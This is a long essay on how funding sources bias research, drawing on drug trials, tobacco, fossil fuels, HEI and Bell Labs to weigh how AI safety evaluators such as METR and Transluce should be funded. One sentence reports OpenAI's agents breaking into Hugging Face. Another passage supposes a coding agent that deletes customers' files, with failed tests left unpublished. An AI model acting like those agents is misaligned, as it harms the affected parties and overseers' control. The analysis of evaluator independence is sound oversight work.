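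Several things changed between the two groups of drugs. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73 percent in five months of the following year. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of results. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major role, but lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have produced much of the improvement without them. The law has been poorly enforced, and by the time of the update the government had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected. The newer trials were also three times as large, and a failed trial with 440 patients is harder to ignore than one with 148, though the team did not test that explanation.

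### Reviews of passive smoking

A review article summarises other people's findings and reports no new experiments. Sponsored and independent authors can all read the same studies, so reviews are a good place to look for an effect of sponsorship on wording. Tobacco companies had their own research council to pay for laboratory work, but they needed only an author to produce a reassuring review.

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. Of the features they tested, including article quality, authors' ties to the tobacco industry were the strongest predictor of a review's conclusion. Authors with such ties were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*.

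The 88 is also an odds ratio, so if 10 percent of unaffiliated reviews had found no harm, about 91 percent of affiliated ones would have. That difference is still far larger than the average gap between sponsored and other drug studies. A company can't explain it by saying that it sponsored the better product, because both groups reviewed the effects of the same smoke.

The date of a review might have affected its conclusion, because the evidence of harm grew over those 15 years and early authors had less of it. A larger problem is that these figures can't show whether money changed anyone's mind. The industry may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to write, as in Holman and Bruner's model. An author would be corrupt only if the money changed their conclusions, but a legislator reading many of these reviews would be misled either way.

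Few of the 106 reviews were systematic, so most authors were free to choose which studies to discuss instead of searching for evidence by stated rules and including whatever they found. Three-quarters of the reviews did not say who had paid for them, so most readers could not have sorted them by funder.

### Energy centres at universities

The evidence on fossil fuels is newer and weaker. It concerns policy more than the physics of climate change, on which Exxon made its own projections. Oil and gas companies fund university energy centres. Senate hearings have covered these centres' reports, although most of the reports never go through a journal's peer review.

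Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, compared reports from 26 centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They collected 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources and scored them with VADER, a program that uses a dictionary of positive and negative words to rate a sentence's overall tone from -1 to +1. Centres with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewables. Their tone on gas was as positive as that of the American Gas Association, a trade body. Centres that depended less on such money were more positive about solar and hydroelectric power than about gas.

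VADER measures the sentiment of wording, and only crudely. In *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, Bordoff and Heal (2025) tried it on the sentence "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" and got a strongly positive score of 0.735. They then went through the 1,556 sentences about gas from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, one of the centres with fossil fuel funding. About a third were not proper sentences. These included tables, page headers and part of a reference list, which ranked as the second most "positive" passage. VADER had rated 68 percent of the 1,556 as positive. When Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT about the attitude to natural gas in each one, it rated 24 percent positive, 65 percent neutral and 11 percent negative.

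Bordoff has a conflict of interest of his own as founding director of the Columbia centre, but his arguments still have to be judged on their merits. The one about VADER is right, but it proves less than he and Heal suggest. Almost 80 percent of the junk text had positive scores, yet removing it would lower the share of positive sentences only from 68 to about 62 percent, so stray tables are not the main problem. Almond, Du and Papp were also comparing centres, and if a faulty tool inflates every centre's score by the same amount, the differences between them don't change. In this exercise, Bordoff and Heal used ChatGPT only on Columbia's sentences about gas, not on its sentences about solar power or on any other centre's reports. They have therefore shown that VADER is a bad tool, but not that the gap is false. A better test would be to have people read a random sample from all 26 centres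 without knowing who wrote what.

Their objection about topics is more serious. The Columbia centre writes about geopolitics, markets and trade, including Russia's gas exports, while many of the centres in the comparison group work mainly on climate and sustainability. A report about supply contracts will use words such as "security" and "growth", and one about emissions will use words such as "harm". The difference in tone could come from the difference in subject, even if funders had no influence on what anyone wrote. Money may have affected the choice of subject, but that would be a different finding.

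Some of the study's results are also hard to explain by funding. Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Comments on Almond et al*, point out that most oil and gas companies that support these centres earn far more from oil than from gas, yet the centres with less fossil fuel money wrote more favourably about oil than those with more. The centres with less fossil fuel money were also more positive about gas than about wind.

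The sample is also smaller than its million sentences suggest, because the centres with particularly large donations are at just three universities, Columbia, MIT and Stanford, which could differ from the others in many ways. Many centres published nothing about their donors, so some in the comparison group may have had untraceable oil money, which would tend to hide a real difference. The fossil-funded centres' reports and tweets were more positive when they named the companies that funded them, a result that is harder to explain by subject matter. Even this could partly reflect courtesy, since a tweet that thanks a sponsor for a conference will get a high score.

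Nobody has yet pooled studies of whether fossil fuel funding shifts research findings, as Lundh and colleagues did for drug company funding. In *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education*, Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues (2024) searched for everything written in English on the industry's ties to universities and found 35 publications over two decades, only 14 of them academic. Most describe or criticise the ties, and few test whether the ties alter research. Such tests are hard to do because universities disclose so little about their partnerships.

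One of the 14 gives figures for choice of topic. Of 82 publications from industry-sponsored energy centres at Rice University and Oxford, 74 were about financial markets, geopolitical disputes and security, and five were about renewable energy. Selective funding would produce this pattern. But there is no comparison group, and Rice is in Houston, where a university might well study the oil trade without industry sponsorship.

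Hiltner and colleagues also cite documents as evidence of intent. A 1978 manual for regulated industries advised companies to hire the leading experts as consultants or give them grants, and warned that "it must not be too blatant", because the experts must not notice that they had lost their objectivity. In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute planned to build relationships with scientists whose work supported its position. These documents prove that somebody tried to influence research, but not whether it worked. Geoffrey Supran, who co-wrote the review, accepts in Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia* that a conflict of interest does not necessarily imply bias.

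### What carries over to AI

The gap between results and conclusions is the easiest finding to use. Anyone can compare the summary of an AI safety report with its tables, without the lab's permission or knowing who paid. An institute could do this for every report that a frontier lab publishes or sponsors, and could have its own reports checked the same way.

AI labs can make unfair comparisons too. A lab that gives its new model plenty of computing time per question, but tests a rival's model with the default allowance, is doing roughly what drug companies did with doses. Such a test can be accurate and repeatable and still mislead. Reviewers of sponsored AI research should therefore check what the researchers chose to compare, and with what settings, before checking how carefully they ran the tests.

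The drug record is less helpful for estimating the size of the effect in AI research. Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 is an average over products that had to pass a regulator, in a field with registered trials and frequent lawsuits. AI research has fewer of these restraints, which suggests a larger effect, but there is no good way to estimate how much larger. Measurements of corporate funding in AI research don't help, because they count money and authors rather than differences in findings.

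AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files. Turner and colleagues could show that five vilazodone trials were missing because the company had been required to tell the regulator about all seven. If a lab tested seven times whether its coding agent deletes customers' files and published only the two tests that went well, no outside body would have a record of the other five. Medical journals forced companies to register trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones, which worked because drug companies want their results in respected journals. A frontier lab can publish results on its own website, so journal editors have much less power over it. The pressure to register tests would have to come from someone whose approval the lab needs, such as a government, an insurer or a large customer.

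Another obstacle is that labs replace their models within months. By the time anyone had gathered enough studies of one model to detect a sponsorship effect, the lab would have stopped selling it. Turner's second article, by contrast, came out more than eight years after the FDA approved the newest drugs in it, and it was still useful because doctors were still prescribing those drugs. A company's habits probably last longer than its products, so researchers would do better to track how a company behaves across many models, including how often its published tests hold up.

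A comparison like Cochrane's depends above all on having many studies of similar questions with different funders. With an effect of the usual size, it needs about 130 studies for each type of funder, and AI researchers seldom repeat each other's work even once. But repeating a test costs much less in AI than in medicine, because nobody has to recruit 440 patients and follow them for weeks. If the lab keeps the old model available and gives outsiders the same access as its own staff had, an independent team can often rerun the lab's test in a few days. When both teams test the same model in the same way, the product's quality can't explain a difference between their results, so far fewer comparisons would be enough.

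## Choosing who pays and through what channel

An independent team that wants to rerun a lab's tests needs money for staff and computing power. A funder can influence the team by choosing which projects to pay for or by threatening to stop paying. How much influence the funder has depends on who it is and on the rules attached to the money. Two American institutes make good test cases because both took money from an industry to study the harm its products might do, yet they have very different reputations.

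### Two institutes that took industry money

In 1954, American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Its formal protections looked good. Outside scientists on an advisory board rated grant applications, and the council's scientific director then decided which to fund. Harmon McAllister, who was scientific director from 1991 to 1999, described the procedure in *Joint Defendants’ Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, his written testimony for the tobacco companies in a government lawsuit. He had never worked for a tobacco company, but he was still a consultant to the council when he testified.

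McAllister may have described the board's grants accurately, but the council also awarded "special project" grants without going through the board. Its head, James Glenn, assured Congress in 1994 that "industry exercises no control", then admitted under questioning that the council had made these grants (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Industry lawyers had asked for them to get research that could help the companies in future lawsuits. Glenn's defence was that the council had expertise in administering grants. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined leaked and subpoenaed company papers and traced the lawyers' part in choosing research through their memoranda to each other.

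The board's respectable grants may have made the arrangement more harmful, because the scientists who won them gave the council a good name that also helped the lawyers' projects. Critics also complained that much of the work the board approved had little to do with smoking, a charge that takes up dozens of pages of McAllister's testimony. The council served the industry's interests for more than 40 years, according to the reference work Tobacco in Australia, and closed only because a 1998 legal settlement required it.

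The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston, studies the health effects of vehicle exhaust and other air pollution. In 1977 the Clean Air Act began to require vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. Relations between the industry and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were poor, and HEI describes the research of that time as "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives launched HEI in 1980 to produce results that both sides could trust. It receives half its core funds from the EPA and half from the motor vehicle industry, according to EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*.

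These sponsors do have some say, since the EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree on who sits on HEI's board. But the board appoints a research committee without consulting them, and this committee selects all the research by competition. A separate committee reviews the finished studies, so the scientists who chose a project don't also judge how well it turned out. According to the EPA, HEI's charter requires it to provide its results to the public as well as to government agencies. HEI Energy, an affiliate that studies oil and gas development, has copied this structure.

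HEI faced its hardest test in the late 1990s. Harvard researchers had followed more than 8,000 adults in six American cities, and reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. When the EPA used this study to justify limits on fine particles, industry groups attacked the result and demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked HEI to organise a reanalysis instead. HEI picked a team that had played no part in the original study to audit the records, repeat the calculations and try many other ways of analysing the data. In 2000 the team reported that the original result held up. HEI, which vehicle makers helped to fund, had strengthened the case for tighter limits on pollution.

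The EPA has also received unwelcome findings from HEI. In 2002, HEI-funded researchers discovered that the default settings of their statistical software had exaggerated the effect of particle pollution on daily deaths, and HEI then published the lower, corrected estimates.

### Which rules made the difference

HEI and the tobacco council both had real scientists reviewing real applications. The difference that seems to matter most is that HEI's committee selects all the research, while the tobacco companies' lawyers could get money for projects that the board never approved. Extra money from a sponsor isn't a problem in itself. HEI has also run "special projects" for other public and private funders, as the tobacco council's lawyer-backed projects were called, but HEI's committee selects them. A new institute can adopt this rule at no cost by sending every project through one committee,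 including any that a sponsor offers to pay for separately.

HEI's sponsors also want different things. The EPA could block a board candidate who played down pollution, and the vehicle makers could block one who exaggerated it. If either side stopped paying after an unwelcome finding, the other could keep the institute open and publicize the withdrawal. The tobacco companies competed for customers, but they all wanted the same answer about cancer. An AI institute funded equally by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have much the same weakness, at least on questions where a bad result would hurt the whole industry.

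Two cases can't show how much each rule contributed. HEI also benefited from vehicle makers' legal duty to test their emissions, which gave them good reason to pay for tests that the regulator would believe. A founder can't create that duty through a charter. Federal testing of frontier models in the United States is still voluntary, so the labs have less to gain from accepting such terms.

HEI was also slow to produce results. In 1986 GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that 24 vehicle and engine makers were contributing. HEI had 49 projects under way at an estimated cost of $15 million, but six years after its launch it had completed only four. That pace may be acceptable for studying exhaust fumes, which change slowly, but an AI institute on the same timetable would publish its first results about models that had been out of use for years.

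### Levies

A levy makes an industry pay for research it does not choose. Because the charge is compulsory, a company can't withhold money from an institute that annoys it or leave its rivals to pay.

In 1988, California voters approved an extra tax of 25 cents on each packet of cigarettes and reserved part of the revenue for research on tobacco and disease. The University of California runs the research programme, and outside scientists judge the applications. Tobacco companies couldn't stop the payments, but in the 1990s state politicians moved some of the research and education money to medical care, and health groups sued. Revenue also falls as people give up smoking, so the programme loses money if its research helps them to quit.

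Italy charges drug companies 5 percent of what they spend promoting their products to doctors. Since 2005 the national medicines agency has used this money for studies that companies have little reason to run, such as trials of drugs for rare diseases and direct comparisons of competing treatments. The levy therefore corrects a bias in which questions get studied.

Even a small levy on AI revenue would raise a lot by the standards of research institutes. A 0.1 percent levy on OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue of $105 billion would raise $105 million a year. HEI operates on much less. The EPA awarded it $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018), or about $5 million a year. If the vehicle makers matched that, HEI's core budget was about $10 million a year.

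A levy needs a law, though, and the labs can lobby against it before it passes and again every time the legislature sets a budget. The public body that hands out the money would also need protection from the government in power. An administration that has ordered its agencies to stop using one lab's products could press a research fund to investigate that lab and leave its competitors alone. A levy on sales also gives the institute a reason to want the industry to grow, but this matters less than a sponsor who can refuse to renew a grant, because no single finding is likely to change total sales by much.

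### Endowments and long promises

An endowment is money that an institution owns and invests, using the returns to fund its work. Once the donor has given the money, nobody outside the institution can cut off its funding or choose its projects.

A long grant gives weaker protection. In the 1990s the tobacco company Philip Morris awarded $15 million a year for 15 years to a new institute for basic research led by the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner, according to *Science*'s *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*. Fifteen years is long enough for ambitious science, but an institute paid by the year has to trust the company to keep paying, and would have to sue if the payments stopped.

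A donor can remove this risk by paying everything at the start, and it costs less than the headline figure. The 15 payments add up to $225 million. If the institute could earn 3 percent a year on its investments, the sum it would need on the first day is

15 × (1 − 1.03⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 179

or about $179 million. A sponsor who offers a long series of payments but refuses to pay the smaller sum in advance may simply not have the cash yet. It may also want to keep the power to stop, and a founder should ask which it is.

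Permanent endowments are much more expensive. An institute that spends 4 percent of its endowment each year needs $375 million to fund a $15 million annual budget indefinitely. Few donors will give that much to an institute that has published nothing. An endowed institute can also decline for decades, since no funder can make it improve. Block grants, such as the Max Planck Society's, are a compromise, because the funder can eventually reconsider its support.

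The endowment's investments also matter. In September 2025 OpenAI's chairman announced that the non-profit controlling the company would receive a stake in it worth more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*). A thousandth of that would be enough to start a large research institute. But a finding that damaged OpenAI would also reduce the value of the non-profit's own assets. An institute given lab shares can avoid this conflict by selling them at once and investing the proceeds elsewhere.

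### Philanthropy and two rules about lab employees

Most independent research on the dangers of frontier AI depends on philanthropy. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

Philanthropists can act quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI asked two outside organisations, Redwood Research and METR, to analyse what had happened. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist worked on OpenAI's premises for six days with two METR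 researchers. The grant is bigger than the EPA's award to HEI for 2015 to 2020. Invested as a permanent endowment, it would have produced only about $1.5 million a year.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that government safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff and philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate. He has an interest in saying so, but the Hugging Face case supports him, because nobody could have passed a levy and hired a team between the break-in and the investigation.

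Charitable status does not protect an institute if one company supplies all its money. Philip Morris International helped set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017 and was its only funder. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* reports that researchers at the University of Bath found the foundation worked as a scientific lobby group for the industry. The Bath group runs the Tobacco Tactics website, so this is a critic's account, but it is consistent with the record of the earlier tobacco council.

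AI evaluators avoid this extreme, but they disagree about money from people who work at the labs. METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, has never accepted funding from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* says it also "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". In an earlier appeal for funds, METR was open to gifts from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

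METR does accept what it now calls "significant free tokens" from the companies, tokens being the units of text by which labs charge for their models. Its earlier appeal named free access as an example of the conflicting incentives it faces. The free tokens make the labs METR's sponsors, and a lab could punish METR by withdrawing them. METR could then buy ordinary access if it had the budget, but it could not buy access to models the lab does not sell, so refusing free tokens would not make it less dependent on the lab for those models.

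Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, generally discloses funding linked to AI developers rather than refusing it. In 2025, 6 percent of its revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 percent from those of Anthropic employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. All of this money was given as unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies. Transluce may do paid evaluations if it discloses them, though it had done none by November 2026. It refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits, and it discloses free computing credits in the research that used them. It holds no shares in AI developers, and staff with a significant financial interest in a developer may not evaluate that developer's systems. The policy follows AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators.

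METR's rule is easier to defend when a company or politician attacks a finding, because no one has to work out whether a donor with 2 percent of the budget could have influenced the report. But METR has said that it competes with the labs for researchers and that fundraising limits whom it can hire. An evaluator that turns down a third of its budget may have to leave some models untested. Transluce's percentages at least let readers judge how much money it would lose if donors from one company stopped giving.

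The 32 percent from Anthropic employees might matter even more in a report on OpenAI, because those donors own shares in or draw salaries from a company that gains when its competitor looks dangerous. Transluce's policy addresses this by requiring each evaluation to disclose money from the developer's immediate competitors and their employees.

Both rules depend on where a donor works, but a conflict of interest can also come from what the donor owns. Transluce counts a gift as employee money only if the donor worked for a developer at the time. Suppose an Anthropic engineer with $50 million in shares resigns in March and gives Transluce $1 million in April. The employee percentage would not include the gift, although her fortune would still depend on Anthropic. The disclosed 38 percent is therefore the minimum share of Transluce's revenue that came from people with a financial stake in the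 labs. METR's published rule also refers to employees and does not mention former employees or outside investors.

### Donors who own shares in the labs

Bak-Coleman (2026) takes this objection much further in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He traced the funders and staff of the 12 research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which asked frontier labs in an open letter to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. By his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities start organisations that evaluate those companies, and staff move between all three. For example, the co-founder of Guidelight, a Forum member, advised OpenAI on policy and then worked at Longview Philanthropy, which funds AI safety groups. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. He then applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest,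 which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

His analysis maps connections and does not compare findings, so it can't show that anyone has softened a report. He also says he used AI extensively to build the map, and asks readers to point out errors. But he is arguing about whether the public can trust these organisations, and the connections matter to that even if every report is sound.

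It is hard to tell how much the foundations own. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, says on its *Governance* page that it is associated with other entities that make "grants and investments", but the page names no holdings. One of its board members, Divesh Makan, is a partner at ICONIQ Capital, the investment firm that led a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic in September 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires employees to disclose close friends and former employers among applicants and to report gifts worth more than $50, and it bars them from trading shares on a restricted list. It does not cover the shares that Coefficient's donors own, which could be worth far more.

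Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, an unofficial reference page, reports that they moved a stake worth $500 million into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. Bak-Coleman expected defenders to bring up such transfers and did not think they answered his point. A transfer is an improvement because it removes the donors' chance of getting richer. But if the vehicle keeps the shares, its budget still depends on Anthropic's value. A finding that took 2 percent off a $500 million stake would cost the vehicle $10 million, and people who sincerely want to spend that money on malaria or AI safety would still be sorry to lose it.

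Some philanthropists see their shares as a way to influence a lab. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* recounts that Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment arm of eBay's founder, took a stake in Anthropic after Omidyar's head asked whether the company would like an investor who cared about its mission. Seeking influence may be a good reason to own the shares, but it doesn't make the owner a better choice to fund an evaluation of Anthropic.

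More money of this kind is coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, or about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Open Philanthropy, has acknowledged that its employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might review the company. Anthropic's own safety policy says that outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. A reviewer that depended on donations from Anthropic's employees might comply with the wording of that policy but would hardly serve its purpose.

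Selection of the kind that Holman and Bruner modelled is probably a bigger danger than the phone calls from unhappy donors that critics often imagine, because it needs no pressure. Donors from a lab will tend to fund people whose idea of AI safety resembles theirs. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder, expects groups that run evaluations for Anthropic's safety policy to do well and groups that want AI development stopped to get little. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants development stopped, has accused Coefficient of refusing her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A funder could also have turned her down because it doubted that her methods work. Nobody has measured whether groups that call for binding limits on the labs get less money than similar groups that don't.

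Evaluators might also be biased towards overstating risk. Many of these donors started giving because they believed AI could cause a catastrophe, and a team they chose for sharing that belief may find danger too easily. A lab's shareholders can therefore be right to suspect an evaluator of overstating risk, even when the lab's critics are right to suspect the same evaluator of understating it.

The evaluators and funders have some reasonable answers. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said that Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes as the labs' leaders. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice the previous year's total, although much of that went to causes other than AI. METR lists a wide range of supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the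 Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But it also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, invested early in Anthropic, a tie that a rule against employees' donations does not address.

The sensible test for a donor is how much of their wealth depends on the labs, because a ban on every donor with any stake in a lab would leave hardly anyone. Pension funds, university endowments and anybody with an ordinary index fund own shares in Google's parent company and in Microsoft. A bad report about one lab will hardly affect a foundation with 0.5 percent of its assets in the labs, but a donor with 60 percent of her fortune in one company might lose more from a bad report about it than she has ever given the evaluator. An evaluator could ask each large donor for that percentage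 and publish it as a range. Epoch AI has particular reason to be open about its donors, because it developed the FrontierMath benchmark with OpenAI's money. Its *Funders* page already gives the name, date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. Adding the donors' stakes in the labs would be a small step, if the donors agreed.

### Speed, size and political risk

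The channels compare as follows.

| Channel | Who selects projects | Who can stop the money | Speed and size | Political risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry council | Scientists, unless the industry keeps a way round them | The industry | Fast, and as large as the companies like | Opponents dismiss everything it publishes |
| Joint industry and government fund | A committee the sponsors do not appoint | Either side can withdraw its half | Slow to start; HEI runs on about $10 million a year | A new government may dislike the findings |
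| Levy | A public body | The legislature | Years to pass; 0.1 percent of two labs' sales is about $105 million a year | Companies lobby to repeal it, and politicians divert it |
| Endowment | The institute | Nobody, once the donor has paid | Slow to raise; $375 million yields $15 million a year | Low, but critics can still attack the donor |
| Foundation grants | The foundation, or the institute if the money is unrestricted | The foundation, when the grant ends | Fast; tens of millions at a time | Critics point to the donors' shares and beliefs |
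| Lab employees' donations | The institute, if the money is unrestricted | Each donor separately, or all of them if share prices fall | Fast, and likely to grow | Readers may see it as the lab's own money |

The political risk of philanthropic funding is already visible. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing evaluators as too close to the top AI companies. Critics have also singled out individuals at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good and that supplied many of the field's early donors. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs, which is true but does not address the complaint about shared beliefs. If officials choose other evaluators for this reason, METR could lose influence without losing any funding.

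TNW also raises a financial risk. If donors' wealth consists of lab shares, a crash in AI stocks would cut the budget for scrutiny just when struggling companies might be most tempted to take risks. Such donors do have the most to give when AI is advancing fastest and there is most to examine, but an institute can't hire and fire researchers every time the stock market moves. It could instead save part of each large gift in good years and keep the reserve in something unrelated to AI.

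A founder who needs staff within a year will probably have to start with philanthropy, since an endowment or a levy takes too long to set up. The terms are easiest to negotiate before the institute has published anything that upsets a donor. Several years' funding paid in advance is better than a promise of a larger sum. Donors should have no say over individual projects, even those they offer to fund separately. If the institute proves useful, it will have a better case for a levy or a joint fund with government, and its first donors could pay for the campaign to get one.

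## Research inside the company: Bell Labs, Exxon and today's AI labs

A frontier lab's own researchers don't have to raise money from donors, and they can study unreleased models, customer logs and failed tests that outsiders never see. But they work for the company their findings might hurt, and it usually decides what they may publish. Two American companies, AT&T and Exxon, ran research departments that did excellent science for decades. Their histories give some idea of when a company leaves its scientists alone and what it does with results it dislikes.

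### How a telephone monopoly paid for basic science

In the 1950s AT&T's operating companies owned or controlled 98 percent of America's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of its local ones, according to Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. The operating companies bought all their equipment from AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which relied on research from Bell Labs.

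The operating companies paid AT&T a share of their revenue, and AT&T spent part of it on research. Regulators let the companies charge enough to cover their costs and earn a set return on their capital, so telephone subscribers ultimately paid for the research, including projects that came to nothing. The funding was steady because people kept making calls in good years and bad. AT&T also had hardly any competitors, so it lost little when its scientists published their work.

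When AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which branches of science would help with telephones. The first head of research planned to cover chemistry, magnetism, optics and mathematics, and even physiology, psychology and meteorology. By 1950 the labs employed 6,000 people, including about 2,000 professional scientists and engineers, roughly 1 percent of the US total. Bell Labs gets the credit for the transistor, the solar cell and the laser. One of its engineers, Karl Jansky, started radio astronomy while looking for the source of static on transatlantic calls.

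In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric. The Department of Defense lobbied against a break-up, and AT&T avoided one under a settlement in 1956. In return it had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents to anyone free of charge and stay out of other industries. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that the number of inventions others built on those patents rose by 17 percent over the next five years, with most of the increase coming from individual inventors and small or young companies.

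"How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation", a study of the 1956 decree that made AT&T license its patents, found no increase in innovation in telephone equipment, where the operating companies still refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made. The patents helped outsiders only in markets that AT&T did not control. If a frontier lab published its testing methods but gave nobody access to its models, outside researchers would have much the same problem as the other telephone makers.

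A second antitrust case ended in 1984 with AT&T giving up its local operating companies. Bell Labs stayed with AT&T but lost its share of local telephone revenue, which had paid for research whether or not it led anywhere. AT&T also now had to compete for long-distance customers. In 1996 it put most of the labs into a new company, Lucent Technologies, which depended on equipment sales and ran into serious trouble when the telecoms boom ended a few years later. Basic research at the labs shrank. Other large American companies also cut back on basic science in those decades, so the break-up probably isn't the whole explanation.

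### An answering machine that AT&T did not want

Even in its best years, Bell Labs could not count on AT&T to use an invention that might reduce the number of telephone calls. Its engineers built magnetic recorders that used steel tape and, according to Recording History's *AT&T's Response*, a fairly small automatic answering machine. For six months in 1934, callers to Bell Labs heard a recorded message and could leave one of their own. AT&T did not offer the technology to its customers for another 17 years.

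Air & Space's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold* draws on research by Mark Clark, a historian of technology, to explain the delay. An AT&T executive wrote in 1930 that if callers thought a recorder might be on the line, it "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone". A company that had failed to sell Poulsen's machine claimed that AT&T feared losing up to a third of its business if people stopped using the telephone for corrupt deals and love affairs. That company had its own reasons for saying so, and some executives may have sincerely worried about privacy. But AT&T also banned other firms' devices from its network, so customers could not decide for themselves whether to use a recorder.

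Bell Labs did the work and AT&T shelved it, so nobody had to falsify anything or dismiss an engineer. It is hard to tell how often this happened, because shelved research leaves few traces. A federal investigation in 1934 reported that the Bell companies owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of them. Most of the unused patents were probably by-products of broad research rather than inventions the company feared.

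The case suggests that a frontier lab could fund work on the mathematics of learning for years and still suppress a study that found students who use its chatbot every day learn less.

### The Schön fraud

Bell Labs later had the opposite problem of publishing false results. Starting in 2000, the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön and his colleagues reported that they could make organic materials behave as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. Other groups tried to repeat the experiments and failed. In spring 2002, physicists inside and outside Bell Labs noticed that figures in different papers, supposedly from different experiments, looked suspiciously alike.

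Bell Labs asked five scientists, three of them from universities, to investigate Schön's work. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) found in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* that he had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases they examined. In one figure, two curves were supposed to show different conditions, but one was the other multiplied by 3.96, except at a single point. No co-author or colleague had witnessed any of the most important results. Schön had deleted almost all his raw data, and none of his working devices survived.

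Bell Labs managers had heard of problems with Jan Hendrik Schön's work in autumn 2001 but blamed them on sloppiness, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002). John Rowell, a former director at Bell Labs, recalled that its internal review had once been far stricter than universities', and thought people had forgotten or abandoned some of the old procedures. After the scandal, Bell Labs told its scientists to archive their computer records and post every manuscript internally for comment before publication.

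Commercial pressure doesn't explain the fraud very well. Bell Labs had applied for patents on the work and had to withdraw six US applications, but the government-funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also had a misconduct case that year. Bell Labs also behaved well once it had clear evidence. It dismissed Schön immediately and released the committee's 127-page report about four months after the inquiry began. The committee followed the US federal policy on research misconduct, although Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* points out that the policy did not formally apply to privately funded work. A frontier lab that pays for its own research would also be free to ignore it.

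Other physicists exposed Schön's fraud because they could read the papers and try to make the devices. Outsiders can check some of a frontier lab's claims in the same way, such as a proof. But if a lab reports that an unreleased model passed its safety tests, only colleagues inside the lab can repeat the tests and catch a mistake. An internal research group should therefore require somebody who did not do the work to reproduce a surprising result from the saved data before the group announces it. Bell Labs had no such rule in Schön's time.

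### What Exxon's scientists knew

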